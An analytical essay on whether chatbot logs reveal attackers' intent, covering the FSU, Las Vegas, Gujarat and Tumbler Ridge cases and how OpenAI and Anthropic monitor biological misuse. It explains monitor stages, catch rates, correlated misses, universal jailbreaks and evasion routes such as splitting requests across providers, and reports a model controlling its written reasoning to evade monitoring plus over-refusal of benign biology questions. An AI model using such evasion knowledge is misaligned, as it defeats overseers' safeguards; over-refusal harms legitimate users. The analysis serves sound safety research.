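Even an ideal reviewer would have had little time to act. Ikner asked about the number of victims at 9:27 a.m., about two and a half hours before the attack. In that time, someone at OpenAI would have had to notice the conversation, decide that it was serious, work out who and where he was, and reach the right police force. The messages from earlier months allowed more time, but they were much less specific and resembled what many students ask about terrorism and many lonely people write about suicide.

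### A tip-off in Gujarat

On November 7, 2025, Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad stopped a car and arrested Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad. According to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, which draws on sources in the squad, officers acted on a confidential tip. They found three pistols, ammunition and about four liters of castor oil. The poison ricin comes from castor seeds, and investigators believe he had started making it but hadn't finished.

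Contacts and location data on Saiyed's phone led officers to two more men, whom they accuse of delivering weapons and scouting possible targets. A senior officer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Gujarat ATS Unravels Ricin Poison Terror Plot* said phone records and interrogations showed the suspects had been scouting sensitive locations for a year. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged all three men with conspiring to carry out mass poisoning in public places, but the allegations are unproven.

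The claim that Saiyed used a chatbot comes from Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment compiled from other accounts. It states that he used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources, and bought supplies online and in local shops. ThePrint does not mention ChatGPT, and neither do two reports on the agency's charges, DeshGujarat's *NIA Chargesheets Three in ISIS-Linked Bioterror Conspiracy Busted by Gujarat ATS* (2026) and News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), from India's public broadcaster. Saiyed may well have used ChatGPT, but nothing in these reports suggests that investigators recovered his conversations with it.

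Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* reports that investigators recovered "chat history" from the suspects' phones, which refers to messages from a handler in Pakistan with instructions for making ricin, not conversations with a chatbot. Such messages are better evidence than a list of questions to a chatbot because they show that another person was giving the suspect orders and may help police find that person.

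The four cases compare as follows.

| Case | Known questions to a chatbot | Did the suspect state a plan to it? | Other evidence | What led police to the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Explosives, fireworks, buying anonymously | Not in the prompts described | Manifesto, journal, searches, purchases | Identification in the truck |
| Florida State University | Guns, media coverage of shootings, busy times on campus | Not outright in the published excerpts | A handgun from his stepmother | Police shot and arrested him that day |
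| Palm Springs | How to make a powerful explosion | Not in the records described | Public posts, recorded manifesto, chemical shipments | Evidence at the scene |
| Gujarat | None confirmed | Unknown | Handler's messages, phone data, seized items | Confidential tip |

### Why a chatbot user may reveal more

Chatbot users tend to get better answers when they explain themselves. The model normally receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so its answer can take into account whatever the user has already said. A student who mentions that he is short, shy and going to church gets different advice about clothes from one who mentions nothing. A search engine mainly matches a query with pages, so adding a few sentences about oneself is more likely to worsen the results than improve them.

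Chatbots also ask questions. While Ikner was asking about ammunition, ChatGPT invited him to say more about what he planned to use it for. This was apparently an offer to recommend a suitable product, but a provider could use the same kind of question to find out why a user wants something.

A chat log also records the exact text the user received, whereas a search history shows that someone opened a page but not which part they read. This record could help prosecutors prove what a defendant knew, but it is weaker evidence of what the defendant intended, since people learn many things they never use.

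The main advantage for early warning is that one company can see several signals together. Suppose one user in ten million will carry out a shooting today, and every such user first asks about a shooting at a particular place. If one in 20,000 other users asks the same thing out of fear or curiosity, about one in 500 of the people asking is an attacker. Now suppose the attackers also write about suicide and ask how a gun works and when the place is busiest, but only one in 250 of the innocent people does all of this on the same day. That leaves two innocent people for every attacker, and few people would object to someone at the company reading those three conversations.

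These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that attackers disclose a great deal. As far as the published evidence shows, Livelsberger and Bartkus did not. A search company could combine signals in the same way for signed-in users, but it would have fewer personal remarks.

### Why a chat may reveal no more than a search

Ikner confided in ChatGPT, while Livelsberger and Bartkus apparently used a chatbot to look up facts. Someone who only wants facts doesn't need to explain why, so the chat log contains much the same questions they would have typed into a search engine. Attackers who plan carefully may be especially likely to use chatbots this way, and they are the ones investigators most want to detect early.

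Users can also lie. Someone may claim to be writing a novel, which should reassure a reader only if innocent people are more likely than attackers to make that claim. If 30% of innocent people who ask a dangerous question truthfully mention a novel and 30% of attackers falsely do so, the claim is not evidence either way. If only 10% of attackers do so, the claim cuts the odds that the user is an attacker to a third of what they were, which is mildly reassuring. But if chatbots answer novelists more readily, attackers will learn to say they are novelists, and the claim will no longer be reassuring.

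An admission is different because few people have a reason to invent one. Suppose that 5% of attackers tell a chatbot what they are planning, and that one in 100,000 other users writes something similar as a joke or in a role-play. An admission would then multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by 5,000. If one user in a million is an attacker, there would still be about 200 harmless admissions for every real one. A provider should therefore take admissions seriously, but it should not treat their absence as a sign of innocence, since 95% of attackers would make none.

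Even sincere-looking statements can mislead. Livelsberger wrote that he did not intend to kill anyone but himself, but federal investigators found evidence in the truck that he had tried to make the blast more dangerous to other people. If he had told ChatGPT the same thing, a reviewer might have treated him only as a suicide risk.

An ordinary question about fiction can also look like a warning sign in hindsight. Ikner asked about terrorist plots in a *Call of Duty* video game, and many players must have asked similar questions. His questions look sinister mainly because of what he allegedly did later.

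A search history can also contain evidence that a chat lacks. Two people may search for the same bombing, and then one opens a memorial page while the other opens a forum that praises the bomber. Investigators can learn a good deal about each person from the pages they chose. If a chatbot answers both people from memory instead, investigators have no page choices to compare.

Investigators who know which forums a suspect used can also look for the people he met there. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Bartkus and Park connected in fringe online forums over their shared belief that people should not have children. Someone who discusses the same ideas only with a chatbot leaves no such contacts for police to find, though he may also be less likely to find an accomplice.

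A chat seems likely to reveal at least as much as a search about what a person wanted to know, and occasionally much more about why. It reveals less about which communities they belonged to and whom they knew. Investigators would lose the most information when someone who would once have looked for like-minded people online instead asks a chatbot only for facts.

### What OpenAI could have known

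The widow of one of the men killed at FSU is suing OpenAI. Her lawsuit, quoted by News From The States, argues that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was contemplating an imminent attack. She says ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

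OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and was not legally obliged to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting, arguing in part that AI chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

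Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sided with the families, and his office opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs, according to its *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. SiliconANGLE's *Florida attorney general issues subpoenas in ChatGPT probe over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the state is seeking OpenAI's policies and internal training materials. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT had given only information widely available online.

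That response addresses whether the answers helped Ikner, not whether his questions should have worried anyone. The busiest hour at a student union is harmless information, but asking for it is a warning sign when the person has just asked about killing three people there, even if the answer is on the university's website.

OpenAI has a better argument that the messages look more alarming in hindsight. Reporters and lawyers already knew about the attack when they chose which messages to quote from a log of 13,000. In the summer of 2024, nobody could have known which of the many users asking about the Oklahoma City bombing would later face murder charges. This argument is much weaker for the final morning, when the user sent alarming messages close together and named a place. A reviewer could not have been certain that an attack was coming, but could have decided without that certainty that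 a person should look at the account.

The families and OpenAI also have an interest in how they describe the log, because the families' case is stronger if the attack was foreseeable.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide

These cases became known as AI cases because investigators found chats and disclosed them. An attacker who asked a chatbot only a couple of unremarkable questions, or who deleted the chats, may never appear in a news story about AI. Published cases can so make chats look more revealing than they usually are.

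Let r be the share of attackers' chats that reveal a purpose, a the chance that a revealing chat becomes public and b the chance that an unrevealing one does. The share of public chats that reveal a purpose is

r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

If 10% of attackers' chats are revealing, and 80% of those become public compared with 10% of the rest, then 47% of the public chats will be revealing. Someone who knew only the public cases would overestimate the share of revealing chats almost fivefold.

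Secrecy can bias the estimate in the other direction. A complaint needs only enough evidence to justify a charge, so Bartkus may have told the chatbot much more than prosecutors have disclosed. In the Las Vegas case, the Defense Department classified Livelsberger's manifesto on January 9, 2025, which ended the local police investigation. Cases also become public for different reasons depending on whether a provider noticed the user before the attack, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, or police found a phone afterward.

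A larger collection of attackers' chats would still leave out people who asked similar questions and harmed nobody, so nobody could use it to work out how much a given prompt should raise suspicion. In the FSU log, for example, the suspect asked when the student union was busiest, but we can't learn from the log how many other students asked the same thing to avoid the lunch crowd.

Ikner's log is also a poor guide to what most people tell chatbots. He wrote to ChatGPT almost every day for more than a year about nearly every part of his life. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week for recipes and spreadsheets might plan a crime without telling it how they feel.

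A fair test would compare chats and searches by the same people over the same period. It would include people who researched similar subjects but harmed nobody, and the readers judging each record would not know who had committed a crime. Researchers could then count how often the readers identified the attackers from searches alone, chats alone and both together.

The Las Vegas police forensics laboratory extracted both Livelsberger's chat history and his internet searches from one of his phones, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*, a summary of the 78-page police report. The summary does not describe the searches, so it doesn't show whether he asked Google more revealing questions than he asked ChatGPT.

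## How automated monitors look for biological misuse: the ChatGPT agent system

Investigators read the Las Vegas and Palm Springs prompts only after the bombs had gone off. No company could employ enough people to read every chat as users type it, so AI providers rely on monitors, which are automated systems that scan prompts, tool calls or outputs and flag or block dangerous ones. A good monitor could give early warning, which keyword warrants and reverse prompt warrants rarely do.

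OpenAI described such a system for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs for its user. The company treated the model as if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but its earlier models had come close.

### What the monitor counts as dangerous

OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts first mapped the steps someone might take to obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. They concentrated on steps that an attacker could not skip, that different kinds of attackers would share, and that AI would make much easier. They considered both novices trying to produce a known biological threat and experts who could do so more easily with a model's help.

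OpenAI then sorted biological content into categories. It calls knowledge "dual-use" when it has both beneficial and harmful applications.

| Category | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with hardly any legitimate use, such as getting around DNA synthesis screening | Refuse |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that makes it meaningfully easier to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent | Give no detailed, practical help |
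| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not equip anyone for laboratory work | Answer |

These categories describe information, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker who ask the same question about a virus get the same label. A flag shows that a conversation contains dangerous material, but a reviewer needs more context to judge the user.

The low-risk category includes much of what people used to look up on websites and can now get from a model's memory. The monitor lets these conversations through by design, so it gives no warning while a would-be attacker is learning the basics, although the provider may still have the prompts. It looks for users at a later stage, when they want practical help. Search engines never offered such tailored help, so the monitor's flags are largely a new signal of misuse and only partly replace a lost one.

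### From a message to a banned account

OpenAI's first safeguard is the model itself, which it trained to refuse or to keep its answers general. The company also runs a two-stage monitor on all ChatGPT agent traffic, covering users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

A small, fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before reaching a conclusion, assigns the content to a category. The system then shows the answer to the user or blocks it.

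This arrangement saves a lot of computing. If one message in 50 concerned biology, the slower model would read only about 2.6% of the traffic, including messages the first stage passed on by mistake.

OpenAI's automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, also examine accounts to identify and ban users who are trying to create such a threat. The company has measures to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may tell the police.

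A false alarm does less harm in blocking than in account review. The monitor has seconds to judge one answer, and if it wrongly blocks a student's question, the student loses that answer. A reviewer has more time and can read earlier conversations, but a mistake could lead to an innocent person losing their account or being visited by the police.

OpenAI tested the account review on people it had hired to attack the system. It ran two days of their conversations through the process, which queued every active tester for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the process works from beginning to end. But the test was fairly easy, because the testers' job was to extract dangerous material, and a patient attacker might ask for it much less often.

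### What the two test sets measured

A monitor's catch rate is the share of dangerous exchanges it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The first stage looks only for biology, so its catch rate is the share of biology messages it passes on.

| Stage | What it must tell apart | Test set | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | Biology from everything else | Prompts and answers representing ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
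| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology from other biology | Deliberately hard examples, labeled by biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

A classifier scores each message and flags those above a threshold set by its developer. A lower threshold catches more biology messages but also flags more messages about other topics. OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology messages. About a quarter of the messages the classifier flagged were not about biology, but these errors do little harm beyond using some computing time, because the reasoning monitor reads the flagged messages next. The 4% of biology messages that the classifier missed are more serious because they never reach the monitor.

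The second test was much harder. Some of its examples were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others were borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. So the monitor would probably catch more than 83.8% of blunt requests for help with a weapon. The test predicts less reliably how well the monitor would catch jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet.

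The monitor's precision of 0.647 needs even more careful interpretation, because precision depends on the share of dangerous examples in the test. If half the examples were dangerous, then out of 100 dangerous and 100 safe examples, the monitor would flag about 84 of the dangerous ones and 46 of the safe ones. That false alarm rate would be far too high for ordinary chats about houseplants and blood tests, but OpenAI picked some of these safe examples because they looked dangerous. Some of the apparent errors may also be disagreements about policy, since OpenAI acknowledges that experts have no full consensus on where to draw the line in dual-use biology.

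### What the stages catch together

A dangerous request gets past the monitor if either stage misses it. If the two stages made their mistakes independently, and the test figures carried over to real traffic, the combined catch rate would be

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

so the system would catch about 80% of dangerous requests and miss one in five.

The combined rate depends little on whether the two stages miss messages independently. It would be 83.8% if the second stage would also have missed every message that the first missed, and 79.8% if the two stages never missed the same message.

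Whether the figures carry over to real misuse attempts is much more important. The 0.960 comes from biology messages of every kind, some of which may have mentioned biology only in passing. A request for help growing a pathogen should be easier to recognize as biology, unless the user hides the subject. The 0.838 comes from examples that OpenAI chose because they were difficult. Both points suggest that the system catches more than 80% of undisguised requests, but it could catch a smaller share of requests from a skilled and careful attacker.

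In 2026, OpenAI tested a whole system end to end for its GPT-5.6 models. The test again used difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations the company's investigators wanted the system to catch, and invented cases of behavior not seen in practice. The system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology overall. This figure and the earlier 80% come from different test sets, so they don't show how much of the difference is real improvement.

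### What a flag means among a million chats

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are very rare. Suppose users have 1,000,000 chats about biology and 100 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that the monitor catches 83.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The numbers of flags are then

true flags: 100 × 0.838 ≈ 84

false flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

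About one flag in 13 is correct. A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is dangerous by 838, so it is a far stronger signal than most records investigators have traditionally used.

The 0.1% false alarm rate is an assumption, because precision measured on hard examples doesn't show how often the monitor misjudges ordinary chats. The share of correct flags depends heavily on this rate. It would be about one in 120 at a rate of 1%, and nearly half at 0.01%.

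Whether one correct flag in 13 is good enough depends on what the company does with the flags. Blocking 1,000 harmless answers in a million seems reasonable if it also stops 84 dangerous ones. Reading the flagged conversations looks feasible too, since it would take about 180 hours at ten minutes each. Sending them all to the police would be indefensible, because officers would receive about 1,000 reports on innocent conversations and would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

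OpenAI says it would rather catch more dangerous exchanges than avoid false alarms, and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. That preference is sensible for blocking answers, but deciding whether to ban or report a user requires much stronger evidence than a single flag.

### Why five misses are more likely than they look

An attacker who needs help several times has to get past the monitor several times. With a catch rate of 0.838, the monitor misses a single dangerous request with a probability of 0.162. If its misses were independent, the chance that it missed five in a row would be

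0.162⁵ ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,000. On this calculation, a monitor that misses one request in six would almost never miss someone who kept asking.

But the misses aren't independent, because a wording that works once tends to work again. If one attacker in ten has a method that always gets past the monitor, and the monitor misses only 6.9% of the other attackers' requests, its average miss rate is still 16.2%. The chance that it misses five requests from a randomly chosen attacker is then about one in ten, because everyone with the working method succeeds every time. That is about 900 times the chance if misses were independent, and the published catch rate is compatible with both figures.

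OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that its checks on prompts and outputs often miss the same conversations. The system caught 87.7% of dangerous prompts and 89.7% of dangerous outputs. If the two checks were independent, about 1.3% of dangerous conversations would get past both. The overall catch rate was 94.8%, which means 5.2% got past both, about four times as many, assuming "overall" counts a conversation as caught when either check flags it.

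For this reason, OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for many different requests. Before the release of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the product. Its testers had seen OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's written reasoning, which a malicious user would not have. OpenAI fixed all seven. According to a separate OpenAI update, the institute's biological tests continue after each launch, and its testers have also used model versions with some safeguards removed.

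OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. This should help, but it probably can't make their mistakes fully independent, since both interpret the same words.

### Whether an attacker would need weeks or months

OpenAI doesn't claim to catch every dangerous message. It argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to return to the model repeatedly over weeks or months, because each stage of the work brings new problems. One answer that the monitors missed would then do limited harm, and the company would have time to notice the user.

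Overlapping misses weaken part of this argument, because someone with a reliable jailbreak might get through 50 requests almost as easily as five. But time also gives OpenAI a chance to discover the jailbreak through other users, paid researchers or social media posts, and to fix it. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance each week of finding and fixing a given method. The method would then have about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of lasting 12 weeks, but a 90% chance of lasting long enough for an attacker who needed it for only one.

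The argument therefore depends heavily on how long an attacker needs help. Seven biosecurity experts who tried a version of ChatGPT agent without its refusals gave OpenAI some support, because they thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and good judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set back even people with some experience by months. But experts from the non-profit SecureBio noticed that the agent could handle complicated requests with several parts in one interaction, where earlier models would have needed more. As models improve, the same help may take fewer conversations and leave the company less time to notice a pattern. An expert who lacks only one piece of information may not have needed many conversations even with earlier models.

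A user might also collect harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and combine them. OpenAI considers this risk low because of an experiment with people who had no background in biology. They took hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous agents, using search engines and other resources for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. Average scores for one dangerous agent were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the other, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

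These results are mildly reassuring, but the researchers designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. An hour-long quiz is also weak evidence of what a determined person could piece together over the weeks or months that OpenAI thinks an attacker would need.

### What other testers found

OpenAI asked 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to get dangerous help from an early version of ChatGPT agent. They submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and another 69 they thought were safe but deserved a second look. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the causes or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. In 25 submissions, testers complained that the model had been too cautious about safe biology.

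The tests also showed that the monitor was necessary. Training alone led the model to respond safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from such testers and 96.9% of risky prompts resembling those of real users. The monitor has to handle the rest, which are probably harder than average because they have already got past the model's training.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three weaknesses, each of which let testers past some of the defenses but not all. It considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It worried most that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. But it also saw an advantage in monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, because the reasoning can reveal how the model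 has interpreted the task.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

OpenAI has since added a monitor that doesn't depend on written text. As a model processes a conversation, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations, which determine what the model writes next. These numbers differ systematically between subjects, so a classifier can learn which patterns tend to come before harmful content. The simplest kind computes

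p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is a list of activations, w and b are numbers the classifier learned from examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and σ is a function that turns the result into a probability.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two of its three GPT-5.6 models and kept them for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. For higher-risk uses, if the model's activations suggest that it may be about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation classifiers also work alongside an updated version of the older text classifier in the first stage of the ordinary monitor. A message goes to the second stage if any of these classifiers flags it.

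When such a classifier raises a false alarm, an innocent user waits only briefly if the second check clears the answer, so OpenAI can make the classifier sensitive. The method is also fast, since the model computes its activations anyway. Disguising a request in unusual wording may change the underlying pattern of activations less than it changes the words. These advantages should apply equally whether a model answers from memory or from web pages.

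Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune a separate classifier for each one. A classifier also learns only from its training examples, so it may not recognize the pattern that an unfamiliar kind of harmful request produces.

Activation classifiers may become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that a user's jailbreak would have the same effect. But they are a good reason not to base every safeguard on what a model writes, which FAR.AI had warned against a year earlier.

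### How GPT-6 Astra compares

The Astra safeguards are much like those of ChatGPT agent, with a fast first stage, a specially trained reasoning model and account review. OpenAI reports that the reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5. For ordinary users, the system also blocks some dual-use help that the model's training might allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

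The model's own refusals improved more clearly. In OpenAI's tests without the monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 97.0% of dual-use requests, compared with 91.1%. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of benign requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. OpenAI reported a higher refusal rate for dangerous requests even though it tested the model alone, probably because the two used different requests and different standards for what should be refused. Some of the answers to the other 17.1% may not have been very dangerous, since SecureBio had noted in its earlier test of Sol that such answers vary a good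 deal in risk.

SecureBio's result for benign requests suggests that the assumed false alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. If the system blocked 4.7% of a million ordinary biology chats, about 47,000 users would not get an answer. The real number is probably much smaller, because test questions tend to resemble hazardous requests more than everyday questions do, and the 4.7% includes refusals by the model itself. Still, the false alarm rate could easily be several times higher than 0.1%.

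### From one flag to a pattern

Combining flags from the same account should help separate attackers from innocent users. Suppose a user has 50 biology chats in a month, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, only about one such user in 800 would get two or more. At a catch rate of 83.8%, someone who sent 50 dangerous requests would get about 42 flags, or about 21 if a jailbreak halved the catch rate.

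False alarms tend to repeat, though, for the same reason that misses do. A virologist who asks about viruses every day might collect as many flags as an attacker. Counting flags alone wouldn't distinguish the two, so OpenAI also looks for signs of malicious intent and for requests that escalate toward something harmful. It concedes that action against accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

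For Astra, OpenAI can respond to a suspicious account without banning it. It can monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it or suggest that the user apply to a program for vetted researchers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can also refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because a person with three doubtful flags loses some help with advanced biology but keeps the account, and the company can continue to monitor it.

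Account review works only if the company can tell which conversations belong to the same person. This is harder when people use a model through another company's app, because all the app's users may appear under one account. OpenAI lets these companies attach a user identifier to each request, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. Someone who spreads requests across several providers would look less suspicious to each.

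A provider must also keep conversations long enough to see a pattern. Anthropic stored prompts to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, which would cover only part of an effort lasting several months unless the company kept flagged conversations longer. In an account of its work on Astra, OpenAI reports that its safeguards now handle context across conversations better, but it was writing about cyberattacks, not biology.

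### Anthropic's fallbacks and the two versions of one model

When a biology question is flagged, Anthropic's system can switch the user to a less capable model, which the company calls a "fallback". This denies attackers the best model's help, and innocent users may still get a decent answer.

The early version of Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards reacted to far too much. The model came out on June 9, 2026, and The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reported on its refusals the next day. In August, Anthropic changed the safeguards so that people could ask about their lab results or symptoms, or study biology, with far fewer interruptions. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude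 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

An 85% reduction leaves about 15 fallbacks for every 100 before the update. If those 15 include all the dangerous requests from the original 100, the share of fallbacks that are correct has risen almost sevenfold with no loss of safety. If the update let some dangerous requests through, the gain is smaller and the system is less safe. The number of fallbacks doesn't show which happened, because it doesn't measure the catch rate. It does suggest that most of the original fallbacks were unnecessary, which fits the calculation for a million chats.

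Anthropic's current model comes in two versions, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification program. OpenAI has a similar program for life scientists, but it still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

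Through verification, both companies learn where the virologist works and what she is working on, which no classifier can extract from her questions. As with DNA orders, though, a qualified scientist who means harm could pass the check.

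## Flagged by the provider: Tumbler Ridge and the bioweapon queries

A monitor's flag protects people outside the company only if someone there passes it on. In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. The company considered a referral, which means telling the police about a user without being asked, but decided against it. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also banned hundreds of users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons, again without telling the authorities.

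### Eight months before the attack

OpenAI's systems scan for misuse, including attempts to further violence, and flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company banned the account for breaking its usage policy but told nobody because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) adds that the system flagged the conversations several times, that employees debated a referral to the police, and that the company's leadership decided the case fell short of its threshold.

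On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*).

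This case concerns violent intent. As far as anyone has disclosed, the reviewers worried about what the user wrote about violence, not about technical knowledge the model had supplied from memory. The user would probably never have typed such messages into a search engine, so the flag was a misuse signal that hardly existed before chatbots.

The messages remain largely secret. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give her government the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026), and the province is suing the company in California. OpenAI is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

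Public knowledge of the chats comes from weaker sources. The magazine *Mother Jones* described conversations in which the user presented violent scenarios as fiction, but *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) points out that the magazine's article does not describe its sources. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) covers a lawsuit that includes a conversation from the spring of 2025 in which the user revealed violent thoughts. If the lawsuit is right, the warning signs probably began before the June flag.

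It is therefore hard to judge whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable at the time. A violent story and a violent plan can contain many of the same sentences. A referral might not have prevented the attack, since the police would still have had to decide what to do about disturbing messages with no clear plan.

People at OpenAI read the messages months before the attack, and some of them apparently wanted to act, but the company's rule for referrals prevented a warning. In Norway, by contrast, nobody at the security service looked up the 41 names on the customs list.

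The ban may even have made the user harder to monitor. OpenAI could no longer see her conversations until she opened another account, which the company failed to connect with the first. A ban also alerts the user that someone has noticed, without notifying anyone else.

### How OpenAI changed its test

O'Leary's letter describes looser criteria for referrals. Reviewers now allow that a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behavior help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

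A rule that requires a full plan can miss many attackers who confide in a chatbot. Suppose half of them name a target, half mention a weapon and a third give a time. If these disclosures were independent, only one attacker in 12 would make all three. It is unclear from the letter whether the old criteria strictly required all three, but a reviewer checking for "planning" would naturally look for them.

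OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, sets out the path from a flag to the police:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria.
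4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The new test keeps the words "imminent" and "credible" from the old one but applies them to a risk instead of a plan. Reviewers now have to infer a risk rather than look for a plan the user has written down. The new test should therefore catch more attackers who say little, but also lead to more mistakes about people who were only angry or writing fiction. Neither document gives the number of users OpenAI has referred, so outsiders can't tell how much the practice has changed.

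O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter of February 26, so OpenAI had apparently begun revising its criteria before the attack. If reviewers had applied the revised criteria to accounts the company had already banned for violence, they might have found this one. Neither document mentions such a review. It would have taken fairly little work, because the monitors and the first reviewers had already picked out the accounts.

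OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess how sensitive its automated systems should be. The direct contacts address a problem that delayed Norway's security service by months, when its officers could not agree on who should handle a tip.

### Two referrals in Florida

OpenAI did report a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI in 2026. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) retells a *USA Today* article about the case. In March the man, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. He described his ex-girlfriend's hobbies and the places she went, and his messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month.

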